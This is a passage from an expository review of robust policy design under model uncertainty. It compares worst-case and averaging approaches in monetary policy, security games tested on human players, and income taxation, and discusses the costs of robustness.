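2. Fit a second model to those errors, so that they can depend on past inflation, output and interest rates, and can persist from one quarter to the next. The researchers also modelled errors in the preliminary figures that a central bank has to use.
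3. Draw thousands of versions of the second model, with more draws from those that fit the data well.
4. Average over the draws to find a Bayesian policy, or build a set around them and find the minimax policy.

To build the set, they separated the errors by speed, from slow drifts to rapid fluctuations. At each speed, they drew a circle for each source of error, large enough to contain half of the draws. This ignores correlations between the errors, so the combined set includes models that are much less plausible than the 50% figure suggests.

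The set based on data alone was too large to use, because in the worst case every rule they tried made the economy unstable. They therefore added the judgement that the economy would probably remain stable under Taylor's rule, which resembles the Federal Reserve's past policy. They adjusted their prior until about 90% of its draws were stable under that rule.

| Criterion | Errors considered | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
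|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the nominal model | none | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| Average, data alone | all speeds | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Average, with judgement | all speeds | 2.73 | 1.18 |
| Average, with judgement | business cycle only | 2.64 | 1.08 |
| Minimax, data alone | all speeds | no stable rule | no stable rule |
| Minimax, with judgement | all speeds | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimax, with judgement | business cycle only | 1.50 | 0.50 |

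The most damaging errors were very slow ones. In this model, a lasting rise in output above its sustainable level causes inflation to keep rising, so a bank that fears slow errors reacts strongly to the first sign of inflation. Hansen and Sargent likewise found that the adversary in Ball's model did most harm by turning brief shocks into persistent ones. When Onatski and Williams allowed only errors that repeat every 6 to 32 quarters, about the length of a business cycle, the minimax rule became exactly Taylor's rule. The rule chosen by averaging changed much less, because averaging had already given slow errors little weight.

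They had good reasons to exclude slow errors. The nominal model describes short-run fluctuations, and their circles fit the draws badly at very low frequencies, which exaggerates the uncertainty there. But central banks had failed to control a slow rise in inflation in the 1970s, and Sims had complained that robustness studies ignored long-run doubts of this kind. Excluding slow errors cut the worst-case loss from 79.1 to 27.9, but the smaller set no longer contains the cases that had caused the largest losses, so the drop is not evidence of a safer policy.

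### A remedy too strong for the disease

*Avoiding Nash Inflation* (Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, 2003) also uses the inflation of the 1970s as its test case. It uses Sargent's model, which attributes that inflation to a central bank's mistaken beliefs. In the model, unemployment averages 5% and only unexpected inflation can reduce it, but the bank does not know this. The bank repeatedly estimates how unemployment varies with inflation, giving more weight to recent data, and acts on the result.

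When inflation is low, surprises make it look as if inflation creates jobs, so the bank raises inflation. People come to expect the higher rate and the benefit disappears, but by then inflation is heading for 5%. Eventually a run of chance events convinces the bank that inflation does not create jobs. It brings inflation down to about zero, and the cycle starts again. The bank never realizes that its own policy changes what people expect, which is the mistake Lucas described.

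Tetlow and von zur Muehlen gave the bank several ways to allow for error and simulated each for 5,000 periods. The loss is based on the squares of unemployment and inflation, and the table scales it so that a bank that ignores uncertainty has a loss of 1.

| How the bank allows for error | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.00 |
| Averages over the estimated uncertainty | 1.07 |
| Guards against errors of any form, moderately | 1.64 |
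| Guards against errors of any form, almost as strongly as possible | 2.52 |
| Box of ±0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Box of ±0.25 standard errors | 0.79 |
| Box of ±2 standard errors | 0.90 |
| Box of ±3 standard errors | 0.97 |
| Knows the truth and commits to zero inflation | 0.77 |

Guarding against errors of any form, as Hansen and Sargent had proposed, made the results worse. The bank prepared for bad shocks but kept its one wrong belief, that inflation creates jobs. It imagined an adversary raising unemployment and responded with more inflation. Inflation then climbed towards a rate as high as 10%, instead of 5%. Even the mildest version gave a loss of 1.03.

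The box works once it is wide enough to include the possibility that inflation does not reduce unemployment at all. The bank then stops trying to create jobs through inflation, which averages zero but remains volatile. With a narrower box, inflation rises gradually towards 5%. The bank does not correct its mistake because its estimates still look precise, which keeps the box narrow.

In this model, a box slightly too small is worse than one far too large. Narrowing it from 0.25 to 0.2 standard errors raises the loss from 0.79 to 1.10, while widening it to 3 raises the loss only to 0.97. A designer unsure of the right size could reasonably choose a wide box, provided it knows which parameter to doubt. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen knew because they had built the mistake into the model. But a tax authority that puts a wide box around people's dislike of work gains little if its model is actually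 wrong about evasion.

### Choosing the size by trial

A designer can try several sizes and keep one that works, instead of fixing a threshold in advance. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) does this in a small game where each of four agents chooses a safe or a risky action. Risky actions can bring higher rewards but may lead everyone into a trap. To get the probability of the trap, add a shift to 0.6 and multiply the sum by the share of agents who take the risk. The probability is therefore zero if everyone plays safe.

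The agents trained against an adversary that could alter the probabilities of what happens next by up to a given radius. At a radius of 0.1, for example, it could move up to 10% of the probability from the best outcome to the worst. The agents were then tested with no shift and with a large shift of 0.4.

| Radius in training | Return without a shift | Return with a large shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.037 |
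| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

A radius of 0.1 lowers the return by 5% when there is no shift and gives nearly four fifths of the largest gain under the shift. A radius of 0.2 lowers the no-shift return by 8% and gives nearly all of that gain. Above 0.2, the differences are too small to be meaningful.

The results are noisy, with only three training runs per radius. The ordinary agents' return of 0.366 has a standard deviation of 0.444, so the return lost by training for robustness is well within the noise. The test is also severe. With a shift of 0.4, four risk-takers fall into the trap every time, which probably explains why the ordinary agents earned almost nothing. The shift changes the game's rules rather than how the agents make decisions, so the result is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar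 human behaviour.

Trying sizes in this way still requires someone to choose how large a shift to test. Several statistical papers from 2026 instead use past data to choose the size. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) warns that a small radius may protect too little and a large one may be too conservative. It draws on conformal prediction, which measures a method's errors on data held back from training, to adjust the radius so that the robust solution holds up in a target share of new cases. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that radii from general mathematical guarantees can be too large, and lists validation and resampling of the data among the more adaptive alternatives.

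In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a network learns to widen the set when large forecast errors are likely. It is trained to choose a radius for the set that only a small fraction of errors would exceed. One term in the training objective penalizes large radii, and another keeps the radius from shrinking to zero.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) evaluates each candidate radius by the decision it produces. In its example, a buyer orders supplies before knowing demand, and each missing unit costs 20 times as much as an ordered one. The method finds the robust order for each radius and the cost it guarantees, then checks how often that guarantee holds on test data. If no candidate does well enough, the method doubles the largest radius and repeats the test.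 At a radius of 1, the set contains every possible pattern of demand, and ordering the maximum makes the guarantee hold every time.

A tax designer could test its revenue guarantees in the same way, but it would need data on how people respond to the taxes under consideration. No such data exist for a new tax.

### What past data cannot rule out

Past data show only how people behaved under past policies. Sargent told Evans and Honkapohja that such data cannot reveal the flaw in a model that is wrong only about untried policies. Hansen and Sargent call this a self-confirming equilibrium, and note that the government's critics must then argue from theory or wait for an unprecedented event.

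If no past tax exceeded 40%, the earlier population that hides half its income once the tax passes 70% would have behaved exactly like people who never hide anything. The relative entropy between the two models on those data is zero, so the detection error probability stays at 50% even after a million observations. More reforms shrank the set in the earlier table only because the example assumed the same elasticity at every tax rate.

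A set containing every model that fits the data is too large. It includes a model in which everybody stops work as soon as the tax passes 40%, so maxmin would never choose a rate above 40%. If the elasticity is really 0.25, a 40% tax raises 0.352, about a third less than the best tax. Any untried policy can look disastrous under some model that fits the past, so the designer would only choose policies within the range that governments have already used. The designer needs information beyond the data to choose a sensible set.

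Experts can provide some of the information needed to choose the set, and researchers have surveyed economists about tax elasticities. Onatski and Williams relied on their own judgement that the economy would be stable under a familiar rule, and their minimax method gave no answer without it. But if a maxmin designer allows for every expert's answer, the most extreme one determines the tax. The experts have also learned from the same past policies and may share blind spots. As well as asking economists for estimates, it may help to ask tax inspectors and accountants how people could avoid a new tax, because their answers could add a missing mechanism to the model.

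An experiment can test an untried policy directly. At a tax of 80%, the honest population yields revenue of 0.535, and the population that hides income yields 0.267. If a regional pilot measures revenue with a standard deviation of 0.1, one pilot reduces the chance of mistaking one population for the other from 50% to 9%.

But pilots can be costly. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen cite a study by Guenter Beck and Volker Wieland, who found that deliberate experiments were not worthwhile in a similar monetary model. Pilots can also mislead, because people know the pilots are temporary and local. Taxpayers may not bother to set up an elaborate way of hiding income for one year, so a pilot could miss evasion that a permanent tax would cause. Or they may delay a bonus until the pilot ends, and so appear more responsive than they would be under a permanent tax.

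## Robust policies and behavioural models tested on human players

Zhao and colleagues tested their robust taxes only on simulated people, but researchers can run smaller leader-follower games with real people. In a security game, a defender sets the probability of guarding each of several targets, and an attacker who sees those probabilities chooses one target. The defender is the policy designer, the probabilities are the policy, and the attackers are volunteers who earn money for successful attacks.

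Security games allow a rare direct test of robust policies, because the same people can face several policies and the researchers know the exact payoff of each choice. The games have also been used in practice. In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security staff with software based on them.

Most of the experiments have three guards and eight gates. If a guard stands at gate i with probability xᵢ, an attack there gives the attacker an average payoff A and the defender an average payoff D:

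A(i) = (1 − xᵢ)·(attacker's reward) + xᵢ·(attacker's penalty)

D(i) = xᵢ·(defender's reward) + (1 − xᵢ)·(defender's penalty)

The standard method, which the airport used, assumes that the attacker always picks the gate with the highest A and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The resulting policy can leave two gates almost equally attractive to the attacker even though an attack on one would do the defender far more harm, so a slightly careless attacker can cause a large loss.

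### COBRA and BRQR

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, proposed a method called COBRA, which guards against every choice that costs the attacker no more than ε:

maximize over x: the lowest D(i) over all gates i with regret of at most ε

Regret here means the attacker's regret, measured in the attacker's payoffs, A. If the limit on regret, ε, is large enough to include every gate, COBRA becomes maxmin. In a zero-sum game, the limit makes no difference, because any mistake by the attacker helps the defender. Zhao and colleagues later put a similar limit on simulated taxpayers.

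COBRA can also allow for anchoring, a tendency to see unequal probabilities as more equal than they are. It models the probabilities people perceive as a weighted average of the true probabilities and equal ones, with weight α on the equal ones. For example, three guards spread evenly over eight gates would cover each gate 37.5% of the time. If α is 0.37, a gate guarded 80% of the time seems guarded only 64% of the time.

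In the experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games with four sets of payoffs. In three of the sets, small mistakes by the attacker could hurt the defender badly, and the fourth was zero-sum. Players saw the guards' positions in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds, or saw the exact probabilities. The researchers set ε to 2.5 points, which usually covered three or four gates.

With the first set of payoffs and exact probabilities, the defender lost an average of 2.19 points per game using the standard method and 0.33 using one version of COBRA. The standard method also did worse than maxmin. Only one player in eight chose a gate that was at least as good for the defender as the one the standard method predicted.

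That version of COBRA also did significantly better than every other method on the first two payoff sets combined, whenever players had some information about the guards. But on the third set, when players saw the exact probabilities, the standard method did significantly better. Pita and colleagues later found a value of α that did better there, but they chose it after seeing the first results. They had expected α = 0 to work best when players saw the exact probabilities, but on most of the payoff sets it did not. The experiments therefore support allowing for mistakes more strongly than they support COBRA's account of why people make them.

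BRQR, introduced in 2011, replaces the limit with a prediction of how attackers choose. It assumes that they choose noisily, with a precision λ estimated from earlier players, and finds the policy with the highest average payoff against them. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested BRQR with seven sets of payoffs and at least 80 people per game. BRQR did significantly better than maxmin in all seven and better than COBRA in five, with no clear difference from COBRA in the other two.

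One of these games shows why COBRA did worse. Gate 6 offered the attacker a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, but the defender lost 6 if an attack there succeeded. The averages below come from the guarding probabilities and the players' choices.

| Method | How often it guarded gate 6 | Players who attacked gate 6 | Defender's payoff at the worst gate | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
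| Standard | 0% | 8% | −6.0 | −0.2 |
| COBRA | 0% | 14% | −6.0 | 0.1 |
| BRQR | 16% | 2% | −3.9 | 1.3 |
| Maxmin | 45% | 0% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Under COBRA's policy, the attacker's best gate was worth 3.2 points on average, while gate 6 was unguarded and gave a certain 1 point. An attacker who chose gate 6 therefore gave up 2.2 points, less than the limit of 2.9 that the researchers used in this game. But COBRA allows for anchoring by treating the unguarded gate as if it were sometimes guarded, which raised the estimated loss to about 3.1 points. Because this was just over the limit, COBRA left the gate unguarded, and one player in seven chose it.

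BRQR has no cutoff and assigns every gate some probability of attack, so it put some protection on gate 6. Many players then attacked a different gate that was unguarded, where they gained a guaranteed point and the defender lost only 1.

Maxmin made the defender's payoff almost the same at every gate. Across the seven sets, it generally had the narrowest range of results and the best worst case, but it gained nothing from people's tendency to avoid some gates.

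### How MATCH limits the defender's losses

MATCH removes the cutoff without predicting what people will do. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, require that when an attacker makes a mistake, the defender loses at most β times as much as the attacker does. This amounts to the following rule:

maximize over x: the lowest value of D(i) + β·regret(i) over all gates i

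The adversary may choose any gate, but the rule treats a choice as less of a threat the more payoff the attacker loses by making it. Hansen and Sargent's penalty κ is similar but applies to statistical distance instead of lost payoff. With β = 0, the adversary's mistakes carry no penalty and the rule gives the same guarantee as maxmin, while a very large β gives the standard policy.

COBRA's policy in the example scores badly under this rule. The defender gets 3.3 if the attacker picks the best gate and −6 if the attacker picks gate 6. That mistake lowers the attacker's payoff by 2.2 points and the defender's by 9.3, over four times as much. With β = 1, the policy scores at most −3.8.

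In the main study of MATCH, 363 people played 8,823 games. Pita and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and compared MATCH with BRQR on 100 new sets of payoffs, chosen so that the two policies ranged from similar to very different. MATCH did significantly better in 42 sets and BRQR in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. MATCH also ran much faster.

A statistical test rejected BRQR's predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. The researchers then took 15 sets that MATCH had won, estimated a separate λ for each (from 0.01 to 1.39) and ran the games again with new players. MATCH still won 8 of the 15 and lost none, and the test rejected BRQR's predictions in all 15. Because BRQR failed even with a λ fitted to each set, the fault probably lay in its formula, which training a designer on random values of λ would not have changed.

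### A better behavioural model

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise but changed what attackers are assumed to want. In place of the average payoff A(i), their method, SU-BRQR, uses a subjective utility:

S(i) = w₁·xᵢ + w₂·(attacker's reward) + w₃·(attacker's penalty)

The probability of an attack on gate i is proportional to exp(S(i)). The researchers estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, using data from 33 people who had played ten games.

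Under these weights, attackers mostly avoid guards. If the defender guards a gate 10 percentage points more often, the odds of an attack there, relative to any other gate, fall by 63%. The gate would need an extra 2.7 points of reward to offset this. In this formula, the same increase in guarding has the same effect at every gate, whereas a rational attacker would respond more strongly where the penalty is larger. The formula is crude, but its predictions fitted people's choices in 51 of 100 payoff sets, compared with 8 for the formula based on average payoffs.

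In the new experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. The main comparison used 22 sets of payoffs, and SU-BRQR did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and worse in one.

Nguyen and colleagues then improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's mistakes with the fitted utility instead of the average payoff, and by tuning β. To tune it, they computed the MATCH policy for 100 values of β between 0 and 5, simulated attackers with the fitted model, and kept the β that gave the defender the highest average payoff.

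Against the original MATCH, the version with the fitted utility won 11 sets and lost 3, the version with a tuned β won 6 and lost 1, and the version with both changes won 8 and lost 1. The table compares SU-BRQR with each version and with other players. All counts are of statistically significant differences.

| SU-BRQR compared with | Players | SU-BRQR better | No clear difference | SU-BRQR worse |
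|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| MATCH with fitted utility | Online workers | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with tuned β | Online workers | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with both | Online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| MATCH, 24 gates, old weights | Online workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| MATCH, 24 gates, new weights | Online workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The robust rule had beaten a poor behavioural model but lost to a better one. Tuning it with the better model improved its results, so a designer can combine the two approaches. Five wins to three is too close to show that SU-BRQR is better than the combined method. The tuning also offers a practical way to decide how much robustness to use. The designer sets β with the behavioural model, and the robust rule limits the damage if the model is wrong.

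The researchers chose the 22 sets partly because the competing policies differed in them, so the methods would probably differ less in a typical security problem. They also tested the combined method only on online workers, the same kind of people whose choices had supplied the weights. A robust rule should be most useful when people differ from those in the data, but the experiments did not test the combined method in that situation.

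SU-BRQR itself came closest to such a test against the intelligence experts, 27 current or former members of an elite unit of Israel's Intelligence Corps. It used weights fitted to ordinary players, and its lead over MATCH shrank to six wins against three losses. Its lead also shrank in the game with 24 gates, but recovered after the researchers fitted new weights to 388 choices from that game.

The experts were only slightly more rational than the online workers, with an estimated precision of 0.91 compared with 0.77. At these values, if two gates differ by one point, an expert would pick the better one 71% of the time and an online worker 68% of the time. The standard method, which assumes perfect rationality, did worse than SU-BRQR against the experts in all 22 sets, and significantly worse in 19. Training and professional experience therefore don't justify designing a policy for perfectly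 rational people.

### Repeated play over several weeks

In these experiments, each game was independent of the others. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, had people play repeatedly against a policy that changed as the defender learned. Players acted as poachers and set a snare in one of 25 areas of a wildlife park, while nine rangers guarded one area each. Each group played five rounds, which took a little over two weeks on average, and about 38 people per group completed all five.

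All players faced a maxmin policy in the first round. The researchers then fitted a behavioural model to their choices, worked out the best policy against it and invited the same people to play again. They repeated this after every round, using a different model for each group.

In the second round, the policy based on each fitted model except SHARP, the researchers' new one, did significantly worse than keeping the maxmin policy. In one park, the defender lost 0.18 points on average with maxmin and 5.26 with a policy based on an improved version of SU-BRQR's model. The policies that did worse included a robust one, chosen for the worst case among all the kinds of poacher estimated so far. Those estimates all came from the first round, so they could share the same error.

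More than 40 people played in the first round, but they all faced the same policy, whereas SU-BRQR's original weights came from only 33 people who had faced ten different policies. Kar and colleagues also attribute the failures to a lack of variety in the data, because the first round showed players only a few of the possible combinations of animals, distance and guards.

An earlier fit of SU-BRQR's formula to the first round gave weights implying that poachers liked rangers and disliked rewards. Kar and colleagues suspected that people perceive probabilities non-linearly, and adding this to the formula gave sensible weights. The original weights may also have been wrong partly because the data came from a single maxmin policy. Maxmin puts more rangers where there are more animals, so such data can hardly separate the attraction of the animals from the deterrent effect of the rangers.

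Some of the models did better in later rounds. In one park, the improved version of SU-BRQR's model outperformed maxmin from the third round on, but took all five rounds to make up for its early losses. None of the other existing models made up their losses within the five rounds.

The players' behaviour also changed between rounds. After a successful attack, 75% of players chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% after a failed one. SHARP accounts for this by making a type of target more attractive after successful attacks and less attractive after failures. It gives these adjustments little weight in the early rounds and more as evidence accumulates. In the second round, SHARP lost 0.10 and maxmin lost 0.18 in the same park, and SHARP outperformed the other models throughout.

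A longer report on this work, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), added an experiment with wildlife security experts at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia. SHARP again did best in this experiment.

For a designer with data from only one policy, these results favour starting with a cautious policy and gradually relying more on a fitted model. They also suggest that the early policies should differ enough to show how people respond, although varying them means experimenting on real people.

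### From attackers to taxpayers and firms

In these games, an attacker's payoff depends only on their own choice and where the guards are. Taxpayers and firms also affect one another's payoffs, so the same tax can lead to any of several equilibria. Tests on one attacker at a time can't show whether a robust policy would avoid a bad equilibrium.

The payoffs in the experiments also put the two sides in conflict. In a security game, some of the attacker's mistakes help the defender, whereas taxpayers' mistakes often hurt both themselves and the government. Guarding against mistakes may therefore matter more in taxation.

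MATCH's rule could be applied to taxes, but β = 1 would no longer have a natural meaning. In the experiments, both sides' payoffs ran from −10 to 10. A government would have to compare its revenue with a household's utility, and the units are arbitrary. Take the earlier household whose utility is its consumption minus h²/2, where h is the hours it works. MATCH's rule then gives a tax rate of

t = 1 / (2 + 1/β)

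The tax is 33% with β = 1 and 45% with β = 5, while the best tax for perfectly rational households is 50%. If the households are in fact rational, the 33% tax loses 11% of the maximum revenue and the 45% tax loses less than 1%. A tax authority would need to tune β, which would require a behavioural model it had some reason to trust.

The experiments apply better to tax audits than to tax rates. An authority decides how often to audit each kind of return, and people decide whether and where to cheat, much as attackers choose a gate. But taxpayers don't see audit probabilities on a screen, and they can invent ways of cheating that the authority hasn't listed, whereas the players in the experiments could choose only from the gates or areas they were shown. The players were also playing for a few dollars.

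Firms have more at stake than online workers and can hire specialists, which should make them more rational. The way the intelligence experts played suggests that the difference could be small, but they were individuals playing an unfamiliar game. A company's tax department works on the same problem every year, can calculate its options and may learn how the authority chooses its targets. The repeated games are a better guide here, because the players adjusted to their own successes and failures while the defender was still learning about them.

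## What robustness costs, and whether it means caution

A government that guards against responses it may never meet pays for the protection if its ordinary model turns out to be right. This loss is the price of robustness. If p₀ is the best policy for the nominal model m₀, and p is the robust policy, then

price of robustness = W(p₀, m₀) − W(p, m₀)

The loss from robustness is the robust policy's regret under the nominal model. It was small for some of the policies described earlier. The robust simulated tax scored 3% below the ordinary AI Economist with familiar taxpayers, and averaging over four euro-area models added at most 0.16 points of inflation variability.

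The flat-tax example shows that robustness is separate from caution, so a robust policy does not necessarily intervene less. The table again uses the elasticities 0.25 and 1, but varies which one the government treats as nominal.

| Nominal elasticity | Nominal tax | Rule | Robust tax | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | Maxmin | 0.50 | 21% of revenue |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | Minimax regret | 0.67 | 5% |
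| 1 | 0.50 | Maxmin | 0.50 | none |
| 1 | 0.50 | Minimax regret | 0.67 | 11% |

In the last row, the robust government taxes more than it would if it trusted its model, because a lower tax would miss out on revenue if people respond less to taxes than the model predicts.

### When doubt weakens the response

The best-known argument for caution comes from the economist William Brainard, who in 1967 studied a policymaker unsure of the effect of its own actions. Suppose that inflation will be s points above target unless the central bank acts. The bank raises its interest rate by r points, and each point lowers inflation by b. Other disturbances, v, average zero and are independent of b, so inflation ends up at

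s − b·r + v

points from target. The bank does not know b, but it knows that b has mean μ and variance σ². Its average squared miss is

(s − μr)² + σ²r² + the variance of v

The first term shrinks as the response approaches s/μ, which would remove the shock on average. But the second grows with the square of the response, because a larger dose of an uncertain medicine has a more uncertain effect. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

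r = μs / (μ² + σ²)

If s and μ are 1 and σ is 0.5, the bank raises its rate by 0.8 points instead of 1. This lowers the average squared miss from 0.25 to 0.20, leaving aside v, which the bank can't influence. But if b is exactly 1, inflation stays 0.2 points above target, when a 1-point rise would have brought it to target.

Uncertainty about v does not affect the response. In Brainard's model, uncertainty leads to caution only because acting increases the bank's exposure to what it is uncertain about.

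Barlevy applies the minimax rule to the same problem. The bank now knows only a range for b, and its largest loss always occurs at one end of the range. If b must be positive, the best response is s divided by the midpoint of the range, which makes the losses at the two ends equal. If b might be zero or negative, the bank does nothing. The table shows the result for a shock of one point.

| Range of b | Minimax response | Largest squared miss |
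|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| −0.1 to 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the nominal value of b is 1, the bank is cautious in the second row, where its policy could be far too strong, and bold in the third, where it could be far too weak. In the first row, the two risks are equal, so uncertainty doesn't change the bank's policy, although Brainard's averaging bank would still act more cautiously.

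The jump to zero is harder to defend. If the lower limit moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the response drops from 1.32 points to zero. At the new limit, doing nothing reduces the largest loss by less than 3% compared with balancing the two ends. But if b is really 0.75, a response of 1.32 would remove almost the whole shock. Barlevy says the worst-case approach has a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in such cases.

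### Why worst-case monetary rules are often bolder

Around 2000, several studies of robust interest-rate rules found that a central bank should respond more strongly to news when it doubts its model. Some economists concluded that planning for the worst case naturally leads to aggressive policy. Barlevy argues that the result came from the particular models used, and gives two simplified examples.

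The first follows a 1999 paper by Sargent, in which the bank doubts how long shocks last. Each period's shock equals ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise with variance σ². The bank sees only the previous shock, and offsets a fixed proportion a of it. Its average squared miss is

σ² · [1 + (ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²)]

A bank that knew ρ would set a equal to it. Suppose the bank knows only that ρ is between 0.5 and 0.9. If it chooses the midpoint, 0.70, its loss exceeds the minimum by 21% when ρ is 0.9 but by only 5% when ρ is 0.5. The error in a is the same size in both cases, but it does more damage when ρ is 0.9 because more persistent shocks build up more. The minimax choice of a is therefore higher, at 0.77, where the excess loss is 9% at both ends of the range.

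A bank that gives probability one half to each end of the range and minimizes its average loss sets a to 0.82, which is even bolder than the minimax response, so pessimism isn't the cause of the boldness. If ρ is really 0.70, the minimax response raises the loss by less than 1%.

The second example follows a 2002 paper by Marc Giannoni. A shock raises inflation by one point, and each point of output that the bank sacrifices lowers inflation by λ points. The bank wants to minimize the square of inflation plus the square of lost output. If λ is 1, it should accept inflation of 0.5 and lost output of 0.5. If λ might be as low as 0.5, the worst case is 0.5, because reducing inflation then requires the largest loss of output. The minimax bank plans for that case and lets inflation rise by 0.8. If λ turns out to be 1, keeping inflation at 0.8 lowers output by only 0.2, and the total loss is 36%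 above the minimum.

This bank has become more aggressive in protecting output and more timid about inflation, so its policy as a whole can't be called cautious. Onatski and Williams's aggressive rule for errors of any form could itself destabilize the economy, so an aggressive rule isn't necessarily safe either.

### Three doubts about the income tax

Robust recommendations can differ widely, as they do for income taxation. Three recent studies build on James Mirrlees's (1971) framework, in which people differ in how much they can earn and the government sees only their incomes. The government chooses a marginal rate, the tax on the next dollar, for each level of income.

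A higher marginal rate at $200,000 discourages people who earn about that much. It also collects more from everyone who earns more, without changing the tax on their next dollar. So the best rate at any income is high if the people there respond weakly to it, or if they are few compared with the people who earn more.

In *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness*, Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl (2020) complain that economists usually find the best policy for one set of parameters and then check how it performs under others. They prefer to choose the policy with the highest expected welfare from the start. In a pilot survey, they asked nine public-finance economists how likely various long-run elasticities were. The answers implied a mean elasticity of 0.57 and a 12% chance of a value above 1.

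With a flat tax, averaging revenue over possible elasticities leads to a different rate from using the average elasticity. Suppose the elasticity is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. A government that assumed the average, 0.625, would set a rate of 0.62 to maximize revenue, but the rate that maximizes average revenue is 0.68. At that rate, total income is more than twice as high if the elasticity is 0.25 as it is if the elasticity is 1, so most of the income the government expects to tax comes from the less elastic case. The average elasticity weighted by income is therefore only 0.47, which is why the best rate is higher.

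Uncertainty about the elasticity also affects how tax rates vary with income. When taxes rise, incomes shrink most if the elasticity is high, leaving fewer people at the top. The government is therefore more likely to find people at high incomes if the elasticity is low, when a high rate does little harm. At lower incomes it is more likely to find people who respond strongly, so it sets lower rates there. This argument assumes that taxes start below the optimum, as US taxes do in the model. If they started too high, reform would cut them, and incomes would grow most where the elasticity is high.

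The size of the effect depends on what happens when revenue falls short:

- If the budget has to balance only on average, marginal rates on incomes above $100,000 rise by about 7 points compared with a schedule designed for 0.57. The expected gain is 0.7% of consumption, or $138 billion a year.
- If the budget has to balance whatever the elasticity turns out to be, those rates rise by about 5 points and the gain is 0.2%, or $37 billion. The government adjusts a grant that it pays to everyone.

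The second case is closer to the position of a whole country, which can't count on outsiders to cover a shortfall. Part of the larger gain may also come from how the comparison is set up. The schedule for an elasticity of 0.57 comes with a fixed grant of $22,353, which balances the budget only at that elasticity. Over the economists' full range of answers, the same tax rates would pay for an average grant of about $22,650, so the benchmark leaves roughly $300 a person unspent.

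**The number of high earners.** Bhandari, Borovička and Yao (2025), in *Robust Bounds on Optimal Tax Progressivity*, doubt how many people there are at each level of productivity, and guard against the worst case. Suppose that the government values top earners only for the tax they pay. The best marginal rate T at the top then satisfies

T / (1−T) = (1 + 1/e) · N / (z·n)

where z is a level of productivity, n is the density of people at that level, and N is the share of people above it. Economists often describe the top of the distribution with a Pareto curve, for which N/(z·n) is the same at every high level. With an elasticity of 0.25 and a typical Pareto curve, the formula gives a top rate of 73%.

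An adversary can now thin out the population at any income level, but incurs a penalty based on relative entropy, as in Hansen and Sargent's method. Halving the number of people at some level incurs a penalty proportional to their number and does damage proportional to their number times the tax each one pays. Because the tax per person keeps growing with income, there is always an income above which removing people is worth the penalty. The top of the distribution becomes so thin that N/(z·n) shrinks towards zero, and the best tax rate shrinks with it, however small the government's doubts are.

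The tax rate approaches the limit only at very high incomes. In a 2023 draft by Bhandari and colleagues, the rate without doubts exceeds 70% for households earning more than $500,000. With doubts, it peaks at 55% at around $250,000 and is still 40% at $5 million. It eventually becomes inversely proportional to the square root of income, so quadrupling income halves the rate. The draft calibrated the doubts with a detection error probability of 10%. The 2025 version bases them on observed variation in income distributions and finds that taxes on below-average incomes hardly change.

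The draft also lets the adversary change how elasticity varies with productivity. The adversary makes the most productive people both scarcer and more responsive to taxes, and this too keeps tax rates below those of a government with no doubts.

In *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation* (Vairo, 2025), the government also guards against the worst case, but it is uncertain about workers' opportunities to earn. It knows some of these opportunities and can't rule out others, including risky ones. Whatever its preference for redistribution, it can do no better than a tax schedule whose marginal rates never fall as income rises.

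To see why, suppose the tax is 40% on the first $50,000 of income and 20% on anything above that. A worker with a safe income of $50,000 pays $20,000 and keeps $30,000. The worker is then offered a risky job with a 43% chance of paying $100,000 and otherwise nothing. If it pays off, the worker keeps $70,000, so the job is worth about $30,000 on average after tax and the worker might as well take it. If the worker does, the government's average revenue falls from $20,000 to about $12,900.

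If the two rates are swapped, the worker keeps $40,000 of the safe income and accepts the risky job only if it pays off at least 57% of the time. The government's average revenue then rises from $10,000 to at least $17,100. (The example assumes, as Vairo's model does, that workers care only about their average income after tax and the effort it takes.)

A flat tax would be enough to prevent these losses if all workers were alike, but they differ, so rising rates help. The government would like to tax more productive workers more steeply, because less welfare is lost in getting them to earn. It can't observe productivity, but more productive workers earn more on average in the worst case, so rates that rise with income indirectly tax them more steeply. The top rate is generally above zero.

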